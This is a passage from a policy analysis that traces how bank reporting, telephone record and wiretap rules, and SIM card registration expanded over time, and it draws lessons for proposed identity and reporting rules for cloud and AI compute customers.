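Anthropic and OpenAI limit the burden by asking only some users for documents. But a company with 100 million users that asked one in a thousand would still collect documents from 100,000 people, 500 times as many as in the frontier example. It could double that number by changing what its software treats as suspicious, and the additional users asked for documents would have no way of knowing that anything had changed.

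## Bank reporting under the Bank Secrecy Act since 1970

Identity checks of this kind began in banks, which have sent the American government reports on their customers under the Bank Secrecy Act since the early 1970s. Over fifty years, the system has come to serve new purposes, send data to new recipients, cover more people and collect new kinds of data. Congress voted for many of these additions in public, and Treasury officials made others on their own. Inflation also brought in millions of ordinary cash transactions that no one had decided to include.

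### The rule that banks ignored until 1985

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 in response to criminals' growing use of banks, according to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals in *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (2026). The act let the Treasury require reports that would be highly useful in criminal, tax or regulatory investigations, so tax inspectors were meant to use them from the start. Congress did not specify how much cash should trigger a report. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972 after inviting public comment.

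Many banks ignored the rule for more than a decade, and the government rarely punished them. In February 1985 the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transfers to and from foreign banks. The fine was only $500,000, but the publicity led other banks to admit their own violations. Congress also asked its audit office, GAO, to review the Treasury's management of the act, and GAO reported its findings in *Bank Secrecy Act* (1986). For about fifteen years the system was far less intrusive in practice than on paper, so anyone judging it by that period would have badly underestimated how intrusive it could be.

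The table lists the main enlargements since then. The Treasury entries include decisions by FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the database of reports.

| Year | Who decided | What changed | Kind of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Congress | Money laundering became a crime, as did splitting up cash to avoid a report | New purpose |
| 1987 | Treasury | Banks had to add up related cash transactions made in one day | New people |
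| 1988 | Congress | Treasury could demand extra reports in a chosen area | New people |
| 1992 | Congress | Treasury could demand reports on suspicious transactions | New data |
| 1999 | Treasury, after public comment | Check cashers, money transfer shops and similar firms became a regulated category | New people |
| 2001 | Congress | Banks had to run customer identification programs, and intelligence work against terrorism became a stated purpose | New purpose, recipients and data |
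| 2005 | Treasury, leaving no record of its reasons | Other agencies began to receive copies of the whole database | New recipients |
| 2013 | Treasury, after public comment | A longer electronic form became compulsory | New data |
| 2021 | Congress | Companies had to report their owners | New people and data |

Congress made the largest changes openly, though not always carefully. It passed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. The "customer identification program" that the Commerce Department later proposed for cloud companies takes its name from that law.

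### Cash reports and suspicion reports

A bank files a currency transaction report when someone deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. The report gives the person's name, address, Social Security number and occupation. The bank must also file a suspicious activity report if it suspects a crime in a transaction above $5,000 ($2,000 for a money transfer business), and it must not tell the customer about that report.

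The Treasury added suspicious activity reports to catch what a simple cash threshold misses. These might have replaced some of the cash reports, but GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that the Treasury did little to cut back the cash reports after adding the new ones. According to the Cato Institute, Congress told the Treasury in 1994 to reduce the number of cash reports by at least 30 percent, and complained again in 2001 that their volume was interfering with law enforcement.

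The form also grew. When FinCEN designed an electronic version, it added optional fields, such as the customer's gender and industry, because police had said these would help their searches. The form now has 57 fields. Although the added fields are optional, FinCEN expects a bank to fill them in if it knows the answer, so banks collect these details from millions of customers. In GAO's survey, an estimated 60 percent of law enforcement agencies rarely or never used the gender field, and 75 percent the industry code. The expansion was public, since FinCEN published the proposed fields for comment before it adopted the form, but Congress did not vote on it.

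### What $10,000 was worth in 1972

In the early 1970s, $10,000 was more than a typical American household earned in a year, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?*. The Treasury has never adjusted the threshold for inflation. GAO calculates that the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, which means that prices had risen about 7.3 times:

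$10,000 × 7.3 ≈ $73,000 in 2023 money

$10,000 ÷ 7.3 ≈ $1,370 in 1972 money

Because of inflation, a reporting threshold that once applied to deposits larger than a year's income came to apply to the cash from selling a used car. McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025) puts the 2025 equivalent of the original threshold at nearly $80,000, although it states the conversion backwards. GAO estimates that indexing the threshold to inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014.

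Banks had filed nearly 50 million cash reports by April 1993, according to GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994). Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million in fiscal year 2025, a rate that would match the total from the system's first two decades in under two and a half years. Stricter enforcement and the wider range of businesses filing reports contributed to the increase.

The $10,000 reporting threshold at first stayed in place through inattention, but officials eventually noticed and chose to keep it. American Banker's *Government Study Hurts Case for CTR Relief* reported that in 2008 GAO favored leaving the threshold unchanged, citing the views of law enforcement. Congress later ordered the Treasury to reconsider the amount by January 2022, but the Treasury had not delivered its review by July 2024.

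Lawmakers have since tried to raise the thresholds themselves. U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1799* (2026), which a House committee sent to the full chamber in March 2026, would raise the cash threshold to $30,000, less than half of the 1972 threshold in real terms. A Senate bill would also raise it to $30,000 and adjust the amount for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). FinCEN's director told lawmakers in July 2026 that the Treasury might raise the thresholds itself, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026).

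Even at the slowest growth in training runs that Egan and Heim expected, a fixed compute threshold would fall as far behind the frontier in three years as the bank threshold fell behind prices in fifty.

### A crime that depends on the report

People who wanted to avoid a cash report soon learned to make several deposits of $9,000. This is called structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986 because it let people evade the reporting requirement. Structuring is a crime even if the money is legal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Nevada casino $160,000 from gambling and tried to pay $100,000 of it in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he rode from bank to bank in the casino's limousine, buying checks for just under $10,000 each.

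The Supreme Court overturned Ratzlaf's conviction in 1994 because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. The IRS later used this reporting law to seize the bank accounts of small businesses whose money was lawful and whose owners had committed no other crime. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

Structuring also led to more reporting. Banks now have to add up a customer's cash transactions across branches, and some record who is making a deposit of only $500 in case more follow. Banks and other businesses reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring each year from 2019 to 2023. An AI developer could similarly split a training run among several cloud companies, so a compute threshold would create the same pressure to collect information on customers below it.

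### Copies of the whole database

An agency must sign an agreement with FinCEN before its staff can search the reports for people by name, but they do not need a judge's approval. Bank customers have had little constitutional protection since *Miller*. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 464 federal, state and local agencies with access to its search tool. These agencies made 2.52 million searches that fiscal year.

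Some federal agencies also have the reports in their own computer systems, where they made another 61.38 million searches, or 96 percent of the total. According to GAO, FinCEN does not track what these agencies do with the downloaded data and relies on them to keep their own logs.

FinCEN signed the first agreements for these copies in 2005. It could not later tell auditors why, because former leaders had made the decision and nobody had written down the reasons. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that FinCEN had also not recorded how it assessed each agency's request and had never checked whether the agencies still needed the data. By 2019, eleven agencies had given about 35,000 people access to the copies, while the search tool had about 14,000 outside users.

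The law requires FinCEN to publish a notice explaining how it shares personal records, but the notice did not mention that agencies were receiving copies of them. One agency was receiving copies without a signed agreement. FinCEN accepted the auditors' recommendations and says it now reassesses each agency's access every five years, though the auditors had not verified this.

These copies of the database are the clearest case of function creep in the history of bank reporting. Giving an agency the whole database is very different from letting it look up a suspect, but each new copy could look like a more convenient form of the sharing Congress had already approved. The official notice omitted the change, so the public had no chance to object.

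Agencies can also search records that remain with the banks. Since 2001, FinCEN has been able to send the names of people and organizations suspected of terrorism or money laundering to thousands of financial institutions, which must check whether any of those named have an account. In fiscal year 2025, it sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 people and organizations and received 64,259 positive responses. Uniform customer records at cloud providers would allow the same kind of search.

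### How useful the reports are

Investigators make a strong case for the system. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91 percent of law enforcement agencies with direct access said cash reports were important to their work. IRS criminal investigators searched the database in 94 percent of their cases in fiscal year 2025, and the FBI linked 5,957 arrests to the reports. The IRS says teams around the country that review the reports seized $385.4 million in assets over three years. Officials told GAO that a cash report may identify the person who carried a company's money to the bank when the bank's own records do not. Avoiding the reports can also draw attention to criminals, because they have to behave strangely to do it.

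But a report on a suspect does not prove that the case depended on it. Only 11.7 percent of the investigations IRS criminal investigators opened in 2025 began with a report. About 90 percent of agencies told GAO that they could have used suspicion reports instead of cash reports, and 64 percent said this would have been about as efficient. In FinCEN's own survey, 91 percent of users considered the data valuable, but FinCEN concedes that low response rates may limit the conclusions that can be drawn from it.

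In 2023, law enforcement agencies opened less than 3 percent of the cash reports filed over the previous ten years. The unopened reports can still affect people's privacy, because a search covers all the reports and can display a person's details in the results without recording that anyone opened the report.

Cato condemns the system for costing $59 billion and generating 28 million reports in a single year while leading to only 275 IRS investigations. FinCEN's counts support the 28 million, with reports of all types totaling between 27 and 29 million in each year from 2022 to 2025. The 275 is also plausible, because the IRS has recently opened about 2,700 criminal investigations a year, and the 11.7 percent that began with a report would be about 316. But the 275 excludes FBI investigations and every case in which a report helped an investigation that had already begun.

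The $59 billion figure is harder to confirm. Cato attributes it to its own analyst, and such estimates often come from industry surveys. The House Financial Services Committee (2026), for example, cites a Forrester study for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, a company that sells compliance products. Cato is right that the system produces far more reports than investigations, but the evidence does not show that the system is nearly useless. The evidence supports GAO's more modest conclusion that the government could collect far fewer cash reports and lose little.

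### Reporting every $200 near the border

The 1988 law let the Treasury temporarily lower the $10,000 reporting threshold in a particular area, because launderers were keeping transactions below it. The Treasury said at the time that it would send confidential orders by registered mail to selected businesses, so that criminals would not go elsewhere. Under current law, each order lasts at most 180 days unless the Treasury renews it.

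In March 2025 FinCEN used this power in a new way. It ordered all money services businesses in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report every cash transaction above $200, or about $27 in 1972 dollars. More than a million people lived in the area. FinCEN said it was trying to stop Mexican drug cartels.

Esperanza Gomez Escobar runs a shop in San Diego that cashes paychecks and sends money abroad, mostly for people with low incomes and no bank account. The shop had never had a cash transaction above $10,000, but the order covered at least 99 percent of its business. She estimated that the reports would take at least 14 hours a day. In the week the order applied to her, she lost more than half of the customers she explained it to. Some feared the government would put them on a list of criminals, and others planned to use shops outside the listed ZIP codes, including one five minutes away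 by car.

A federal court blocked the order in San Diego and the neighboring county, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in July 2026. It held that FinCEN's order was probably a general rule, which requires public comment. FinCEN had also failed to consider what compliance would cost. The government produced a memo to show that it had, but the memo was an undated, heavily redacted draft that nobody had formally approved. One judge dissented because he thought the shop had not proved it would suffer irreparable harm.

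Although the order was public, the court insisted on the debate that Koops says is missing in function creep. The ruling is preliminary, and the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the order was an unreasonable search. Papers, Please! (2026), a civil liberties site, points out that the courts considered the rights of the businesses but not those of the customers named in the reports.

FinCEN had meanwhile replaced the order twice, raising the threshold to $1,000 in September 2025 and extending the order to more of the border region, including the county around Phoenix, in March 2026. After the ruling it dropped California and Arizona, according to *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) by the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represent Gomez Escobar. Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest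 border* (2026) reports that the latest version covers parts of Texas and New Mexico until March 1, 2027. By then FinCEN will have been using these orders for nearly two years, although each can last no more than 180 days.

### An ownership register that shrank

The reporting system can also shrink. Criminals often hide money in companies that conceal who owns them. A 2016 Treasury rule made banks identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of a company opening an account, the same share that Egan and Heim later proposed for compute. Congress went further in 2021 and required most small companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN.

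The Treasury exempted American companies in 2025, before most of the system was in use. On August 11, 2026, it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already submitted, according to the law firm Sidley. Governments rarely give up such a database, but the decision shows that deletion is possible when officials want it. Critics complained that the Treasury was asking banks for more reports while depriving them of ownership data that could make investigations more effective (Novak, 2026, *Treasury Urges More AML Monitoring While Shedding Key Transparency Tool Critics Say*).

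### Bank reports and immigration

Many of the additional reports concern immigration. In November 2025 FinCEN urged financial institutions to report cross-border transfers involving undocumented immigrants, according to American Banker's *Banks effectively deputized in Trump's immigration fight*. In May 2026 President Trump signed *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System*, an order telling regulators to consider stricter customer identification rules and the risks of identity cards issued by foreign consulates, which some immigrants use to open accounts.

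In June 2026 FinCEN asked banks to look for employers who hire people without permission to work. The Treasury Department's *FinCEN Asks Financial Institutions to Detect and Report Illicit Activity* says such employers often commit payroll tax fraud and identity theft, and describes a scheme that cost the country more than $38 million. Detecting tax fraud was always one of the act's purposes, so the Treasury can fairly argue that it is using the system as Congress intended.

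Beyond fraud, the advisory encourages banks to consider whether a customer's use of an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number may be a sign of risk. The IRS gives these numbers to people who have to file taxes but cannot get a Social Security number, including many undocumented immigrants. Customers could therefore come under suspicion for using a number they need to file their taxes. FinCEN also invites banks to send tips about employers to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations.

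The advisory is guidance, so Congress did not vote on it, but banks have good reason to follow it because FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025. The government announced this new emphasis, and the act's purposes are broad enough to allow much of it. Whether it becomes function creep depends largely on how ICE uses the reports. ICE investigates money laundering as well as immigration offenses, and it already has the bank reports in its own systems. If its agents began searching the reports for people to deport, the people named in them would have no way of knowing, and FinCEN's published search totals would not separate those searches from others.

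## Telephone records and wiretap rules

Congress made most of the large changes to bank reporting in public. Regulators and courts played a larger role in expanding the rules on telephone records, and one American court did so in secret. Legislators and judges later reversed several of these changes, though rarely completely.

| Date | Place | What changed | Kind of expansion | Legal route | Reversal |
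|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Britain | Local councils could request phone records | New recipients and purposes | Order approved by Parliament | Tightened in 2012 and 2018 |
| Before 2015 | Australia | Councils and other minor authorities could request phone records | New recipients and purposes | Broad wording in a statute | Partial, in 2015 |
| 2005 | United States | Broadband and internet-call companies had to make their networks ready for wiretaps | New people | Regulator's reinterpretation, after public comment | None |
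| 2006 | United States | An intelligence agency received records of nearly all calls under a court order | New people and recipients | Secret court order | Ended by Congress in 2015 |
| 2006 | European Union | Companies had to keep call and internet records for at least six months | New data | EU directive | Annulled in 2014 |
| 2024 | European Union | Stored internet addresses could be used in copyright cases | New purpose | Court ruling | None |

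### Networks built for wiretaps

Police used to tap a telephone by finding the copper wires that ran to the caller's home. Digital networks made this much harder, so in 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telecommunications carriers to build networks that can carry out a lawful wiretap. CALEA did not change the other laws that determine when police may listen, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit noted in *American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission* (2006). The proposed cloud rule would similarly make the subpoena power more useful without changing it.

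Congress excluded "information services" from CALEA, defining them to include storing, processing and retrieving information over a network. But it let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extend the law to any service that replaced a substantial part of local telephone service, if doing so was in the public interest.

In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply CALEA to internet companies. They said companies without wiretap equipment were compromising investigations. The FCC received thousands of pages of comments from more than 40 parties. Its *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) extended CALEA to broadband companies and to internet calling services that connect with ordinary telephones.

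In 2002 the FCC had classified cable broadband as an information service under a different law that defined the term almost identically, which made it harder to apply CALEA to broadband. The FCC got around this by separating the part of broadband that carries data from services such as email storage and web hosting. CALEA covered the part that carries data because it had replaced the telephone line people used for dial-up internet, while the other services remained exempt.

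Universities feared that they would have to rebuild their private networks, and the American Council on Education challenged the rule but lost two to one in June 2006. The majority found the FCC's reading of the law reasonable, which was enough under the legal doctrine of the time, without deciding whether it was the best one. In his dissent, Judge Edwards called the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook". He accepted that the police might need the extension, but thought the FCC should have asked Congress for it. CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal* reports that Senator Patrick Leahy, CALEA's main sponsor, also thought the ruling contradicted Congress's intent.

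The extension brought more companies and their customers under an existing duty without changing the duty's purpose. It was too public to be function creep in Koops's sense, although the legislators who wrote the exemption might not have recognized it. An agency would find such an extension harder today because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the doctrine that had made judges accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If the Commerce Department tried to use Trump's 2021 order about hackers to require reports on AI training, it would probably have to persuade a court that its reading of the underlying statute was the best one.

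American judges authorized about 1,150 wiretaps in criminal cases in 1994, 1,770 in 2005 and 3,200 in 2010, according to the federal courts' annual reports. Most of the later ones were for mobile phones in drug investigations, so extending the wiretap rules to broadband probably explains little of the increase.

### Salt Typhoon

A network that is ready for wiretaps contains equipment for intercepting calls and often a record of whose calls the police are intercepting, both of which would be useful to foreign spies.

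In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that American investigators had requested under court orders. According to SecureWorld (2024), the hackers had been inside the networks for "months or longer".

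The hacking group Salt Typhoon got into at least nine American companies and reached the wiretap systems of several of them, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025). Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) explains that these systems can hold court orders for spying on suspected foreign agents. China might therefore have learned which of its agents the FBI was watching, though officials would not say which intelligence systems the hackers had reached.

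The Record reported that the hackers had targeted officials from both presidential campaigns, and that American agencies thought the hackers probably still had access in December 2024. By April 2026, officials said the group had compromised companies in more than 80 countries and collected over a million American call records, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Warn Lagging IT And Communications Technology Threatens U.S. Security* (2026).

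CALEA is only partly to blame. The access it requires gave the hackers something extra to find once they were inside. But officials said the espionage began with much broader aims than the wiretap systems, and phone companies would have had call records to steal anyway because they use them for billing.

Investigators' own computers are vulnerable too. On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps, and the government later classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Paganini writes in *FBI probing intrusion into a system managing sensitive surveillance information* (2026) that the network held records of the numbers suspects had called and personal details of people under investigation.

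A register of AI developers would be an obvious target for the same kind of spies. The AI training reports in the 2024 proposal would include details of each developer's security, and anyone who stole the reports could use those details to help steal the models.

In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA also requires phone companies to protect sensitive phone data from hackers, according to EPIC (2025). The FCC later rolled back the safeguards it had adopted after the Salt Typhoon hacks, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*. In September 2026 Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to create voluntary security standards and an optional certificate, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. Companies would still have to build in wiretap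 access.

### What "relevant" came to mean

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI obtain business records that were relevant to an authorized investigation. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears requests for intelligence surveillance in secret, began using it to order certain phone companies to send the National Security Agency (NSA) records of nearly all their customers' calls. The court renewed these orders about every ninety days. Each record showed the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not what anyone said.

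The NSA had been collecting such records since late 2001 on the president's orders, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) explains. The board is an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. In 2006 the court gave a legal basis to collection that had been running for more than four years.

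The government argued that all the records were relevant because investigators could not know beforehand which calls would connect one terrorist to another and needed the whole set to find them. In seeking approval, it relied heavily on a secret 2004 ruling that had allowed bulk collection of internet records under another provision. The court did not explain its reasoning about telephone records in an opinion until August 2013, two months after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the program to the press.

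The board's majority concluded that section 215 did not authorize the program, for four reasons:

- The records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Records of the whole nation's calls could be "relevant" only if the word had no limit.
- The companies had to send new records every day, but the law covered only records they already had.
- The law let the FBI obtain records, not the NSA.

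Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program* quotes the board's summary of the government's position, that "essentially all telephone records are relevant to essentially all international terrorism investigations". The same argument could justify collecting almost any record. For example, cloud customers' records would be relevant to AI safety because a dangerous developer might be among the customers.

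Congress twice extended section 215 while the program was running, and the government's defenders took this as approval. The board disagreed, partly because the public could not have known what Congress was supposedly approving.

### How the NSA searched the records

Before analysts could search for a phone number, one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analysts could then look up every number in contact with the first one, every number in contact with those, and every number one step further out. If each phone had 100 contacts and none of them overlapped, a single search could reach about a million people:

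100 + 100² + 100³ = 1,010,100 phone numbers

Real contacts overlap, so the true number would be smaller. Officials said they had searched for fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012, but that figure excludes the people reached through the chain of contacts from each one.

The board found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. Otherwise it mostly produced leads that duplicated the FBI's own work, or reassured investigators that a foreign plot had no American connection.

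Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed that the program was illegal and should end. But the government was collecting the call records of most Americans and had few results after seven years, even if a defender could argue that the program, like insurance, can be worth having in years when it isn't needed.

The board found no significant intentional misuse, but it warned of "mission creep" and blackmail as future dangers. The rule limiting searches to terrorism therefore seems to have held, and the records did not become a general police database. The expansion happened earlier, when a power to get records for an investigation became a power to collect nearly everyone's records. This fits Koops's definition closely, because the public did not know about the transformation and so could not debate it.

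### Two years to end the program

In January 2014 the board recommended ending bulk collection, but a year later the government had not done so, according to Common Dreams (2015). In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that section 215 did not authorize the program. Congress ended it the following month with the USA FREEDOM Act. Under the act, the phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need a court order to get those of a particular number and its contacts.

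The replacement was much narrower in whom it could target, but the government still reported receiving about 434 million call records in 2018 from orders covering 11 targets, a total that included duplicates. The NSA deleted about three years of records that year because companies had sent some it had no right to receive. It stopped using the program by early 2019, and the legal authority for it lapsed in 2020.

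No public count exists of the records collected before 2015, so an exact comparison is not possible. But the court orders then covered nearly every call the companies handled, so the number did fall. It took a leak, a critical report, an appeals court ruling and an act of Congress to achieve that reduction.

### The directive to keep everyone's records

In Europe, the main problem for the police was that phone companies deleted records they no longer needed for billing. After bombings in Madrid and London, the European Union adopted the Data Retention Directive in 2006. According to Agence Europe, it made companies keep data for six months to two years on the source, destination, time, length and type of communications, and on the location of mobile phones. The stated purpose was to investigate serious crime, which each country could define for itself.

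In 2011 the European Commission estimated that authorities were making more than two million requests a year for this data. No comparable figure exists for the years before the directive, so its effect on demand cannot be measured. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), researchers for the European Parliament, report in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* that about 70 percent of the data authorities requested was no more than three months old, and about 90 percent no more than six. A two-year requirement therefore kept everyone's records for another 18 months to supply the remaining 10 percent or so.

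On April 8, 2014, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive. It objected that companies had to keep data about everybody, including people with no connection to crime, and that the directive did not properly limit who could see the data or require a court or independent body to approve access first.

Annulling the directive did not automatically repeal the laws that countries had passed to carry it out. In 2020 the European Parliament was still asking for action against governments that had kept such laws. Mildebrath and González Vidal found that Austria and Slovenia now impose no general duty to retain data, while Italy in effect requires companies to keep traffic data for six years for organized crime and terrorism cases.

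The Court has since ranked the purposes that can justify retention. A government may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to protect national security from a serious threat, but it must target retention more narrowly to fight serious crime. Investigators may use stored data for a more important purpose than the one that justified keeping it, but not for a less important one.

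France has found ways to loosen both rules. The scholar L. M. Landerer, whom Mildebrath and González Vidal cite, argues that it has "creatively" used the national security exception to make general retention normal. French authorities have affirmed a continuous threat since 1994, and a purpose limit is weak if the government itself decides how long the exception lasts. Investigators of serious crime also appear able to order companies to preserve data kept for national security and then obtain it for their own, less important purpose. French courts have accepted the general approach, but experts still disagree about whether it complies with EU law.

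### School places and phone bills in Britain

Britain let local councils see phone records before the EU adopted its directive. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allowed public authorities to obtain communications data for purposes that included preventing or detecting any crime. Communications data covers facts about a call or message but not its content. After a public outcry in 2002, the government withdrew a plan to give this power to councils and many other bodies, but Parliament approved a narrower version in 2003. Councils could then find out who owned a phone number and see itemized bills, but not where the phone had been.

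Newspapers often described the act as an anti-terrorism law, so many people were shocked in 2008 to learn that the council in Poole, on the south coast, had used it to follow a family for about three weeks. The council wanted to know whether the family lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal ruled in 2010 that the surveillance had been unlawful.

In the Poole case, which is often wrongly described as a phone records case, officials watched the family in person under a different part of the act. How far the law had crept is also debatable, because its text had always covered ordinary crime. Councils that used phone records to catch dishonest traders were doing what Parliament had allowed, although the public had heard much more about the law's use against terrorists.

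The commissioner who oversaw the system counted roughly 500,000 requests for communications data from all authorities in 2008. Councils made about 1,500 of them, or about 0.3 percent, but attracted a great deal of the criticism.

From 2012, councils needed a magistrate's approval to obtain records. In 2018, after another European court ruling, the government allowed access to the more revealing records only for serious crime. An independent office later took over approvals. Parliament restricted the earlier expansion of access but let councils keep some of it.

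### How Australian councils got around a shorter list

Until 2015, Australian law let any body that enforced fines or protected public revenue ask phone companies for metadata, the Australian term for these records. No judge had to approve the request. About 80 bodies had access, including the council of Wyndham, on the edge of Melbourne, which was pursuing minor offenses.

In 2015 the Australian parliament required companies to keep metadata for two years and cut the number of authorities that could request it to about 20. Requests fell only slightly, from about 330,000 in 2012–13 to about 300,000 in 2016–17, because the police had always made most of them.

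Bodies outside the shorter list could still obtain records. An older telecommunications law let companies disclose them whenever another law required or authorized it, so councils could use their general powers to demand documents. In 2018 the telecommunications industry told parliament that dozens of bodies outside the list had requested records, and in 2020 a parliamentary committee recommended closing this route.

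The proposed American cloud rule has a similar weakness because it makes an exception for otherwise lawful access. A list of approved recipients would not limit access much if every other agency could use its existing powers to obtain the data.

### Internet addresses and film piracy

In April 2024 the Court of Justice allowed stored IP addresses to be used for a much less serious purpose than the one behind the old directive. The case concerned a French agency that combats illegal file sharing. Copyright owners collect the IP addresses of people who share films or music, and the agency asks internet companies for the matching names. It sends warnings first and can refer repeat offenders to prosecutors.

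The Court had previously held that keeping everyone's IP addresses was generally a serious intrusion, because someone could combine them with other data to learn about a person's private life. It now accepted that countries could require companies to keep the addresses to identify copyright offenders. But companies had to keep different categories of data separate, in a "watertight" way, so that nobody could build a picture of a person's life. If the agency's later steps risked revealing such a picture, a court or independent body had to approve them first.

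The agency had been identifying people this way for more than a decade, so the court was approving an existing practice, much as Denmark's parliament did with the country's police DNA database. The ruling still extended what European law permits from serious crime to ordinary copyright offenses.

Mildebrath and González Vidal report that some scholars see the ruling as a complete change of direction, while others think it applies only to the particular French arrangement. M. Rojszczak doubts that the Court took seriously enough authorities' ability to combine data and draw conclusions from it. Joachim Herrmann, Bavaria's interior minister, supports the Court's reasoning and thinks preserving data only after a crime comes to light would not be an adequate alternative.

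That alternative, called a "quick freeze", intrudes much less on people nobody suspects. But it cannot recover an address that a company deleted before the investigation began, which is a reasonable argument for general retention, especially for crimes committed entirely online.

### EU data retention in 2026

The Commission planned to finish studying a new retention law in the first quarter of 2026 and possibly propose one by the middle of the year. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, says most member states support new legislation. But by July, Mildebrath and González Vidal thought the prospects were less certain because at least one influential country had reservations. The Commission had not yet made a proposal.

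Governments want broader data retention powers than the old directive gave them. Most favor keeping data for about a year, with a minimum of six months. heise online's *Data Retention* reports that several are considering extending the retention duty to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Signal deliberately avoids collecting some of this data, so the law would have to make the company start creating those records.

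Evidence that retention works is still thin. A 2020 study for the Commission found that police could not provide reliable figures on how often the data had decided a case. A 2026 study of 11 countries from 2000 to 2019 found that crime fell significantly, starting at least a year after they introduced retention. The apparent cause was deterrence rather than additional arrests. This is some of the best evidence for retention, but it also points to a possible harm, since people who avoid crime because they feel watched may also avoid calling a journalist or a lawyer.

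Estonia's justice ministry drafted a law in July 2026 to end general retention of phone traffic and location data, but withdrew the draft for further work, according to ERR News' *Estonia weighs limits on bulk communications‑data retention*. Under the draft, companies would still have to keep IP addresses and the data needed to identify users. So even a government that wanted much less surveillance would keep roughly the kinds of records that the American cloud rule would require.

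The Court may soon relax its limits again. On September 3, 2026, its adviser Maciej Szpunar proposed letting governments order general retention of all traffic and location data if watertight separation lasted for the whole storage period (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Retention of electronic communications data*, 2026). He still thought Belgium's 2022 law went too far, because it lacks such separation and lets companies decide some of what they keep and for how long.

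His opinion does not bind the Court, as Mondaq's *AG Opinion Flags New Data Retention Compliance Risks For Irish Telecoms* notes. If the judges follow it, Europeans' privacy will depend more on whether companies keep the records separate than on whether they keep them at all. A later government could order companies to combine records they already have more easily than it could get them to recreate records they never kept.

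## Compulsory SIM card registration

A phone company's records show which numbers called each other, but they identify a person only if someone knows whose numbers they are. Customers with a monthly contract have usually given the company their name and billing details. Prepaid customers could often buy a SIM card, the chip that connects a phone to the network, from a street seller for cash and start calling without giving their name. Most governments have now ended this by requiring almost everyone with a phone to prove who they are.

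### What registration requires

To register a prepaid SIM card, a customer typically provides a name, an address, a national identification number and proof of identity. Existing customers must register by a deadline or lose service. *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2020*, a report from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, counted 155 countries with such rules. Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* gives 157 for early 2021, which appears to be the latest worldwide figure from either organization.

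Some countries also collect fingerprints or face scans, and governments can add requirements later. Cullen International's *SIM card registration in sub-Saharan Africa* (2023) found compulsory registration in all 17 countries it surveyed, and some had recently added new elements to older rules. According to GSMA's *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2021 infographic* (2021), 37 percent of the countries that require registration have no comprehensive data protection or privacy law. That would be about 58 of the 157.

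Governments usually justify compulsory SIM card registration as a way to prevent crime. When a kidnapper calls a family to demand money, the family's phone shows the number, but the number is of little use if nobody knows who bought the card. Registration should give the police a name and make criminals more reluctant to call. But criminals can avoid this by stealing a phone or paying someone else to buy the card.

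### Whether crime fell

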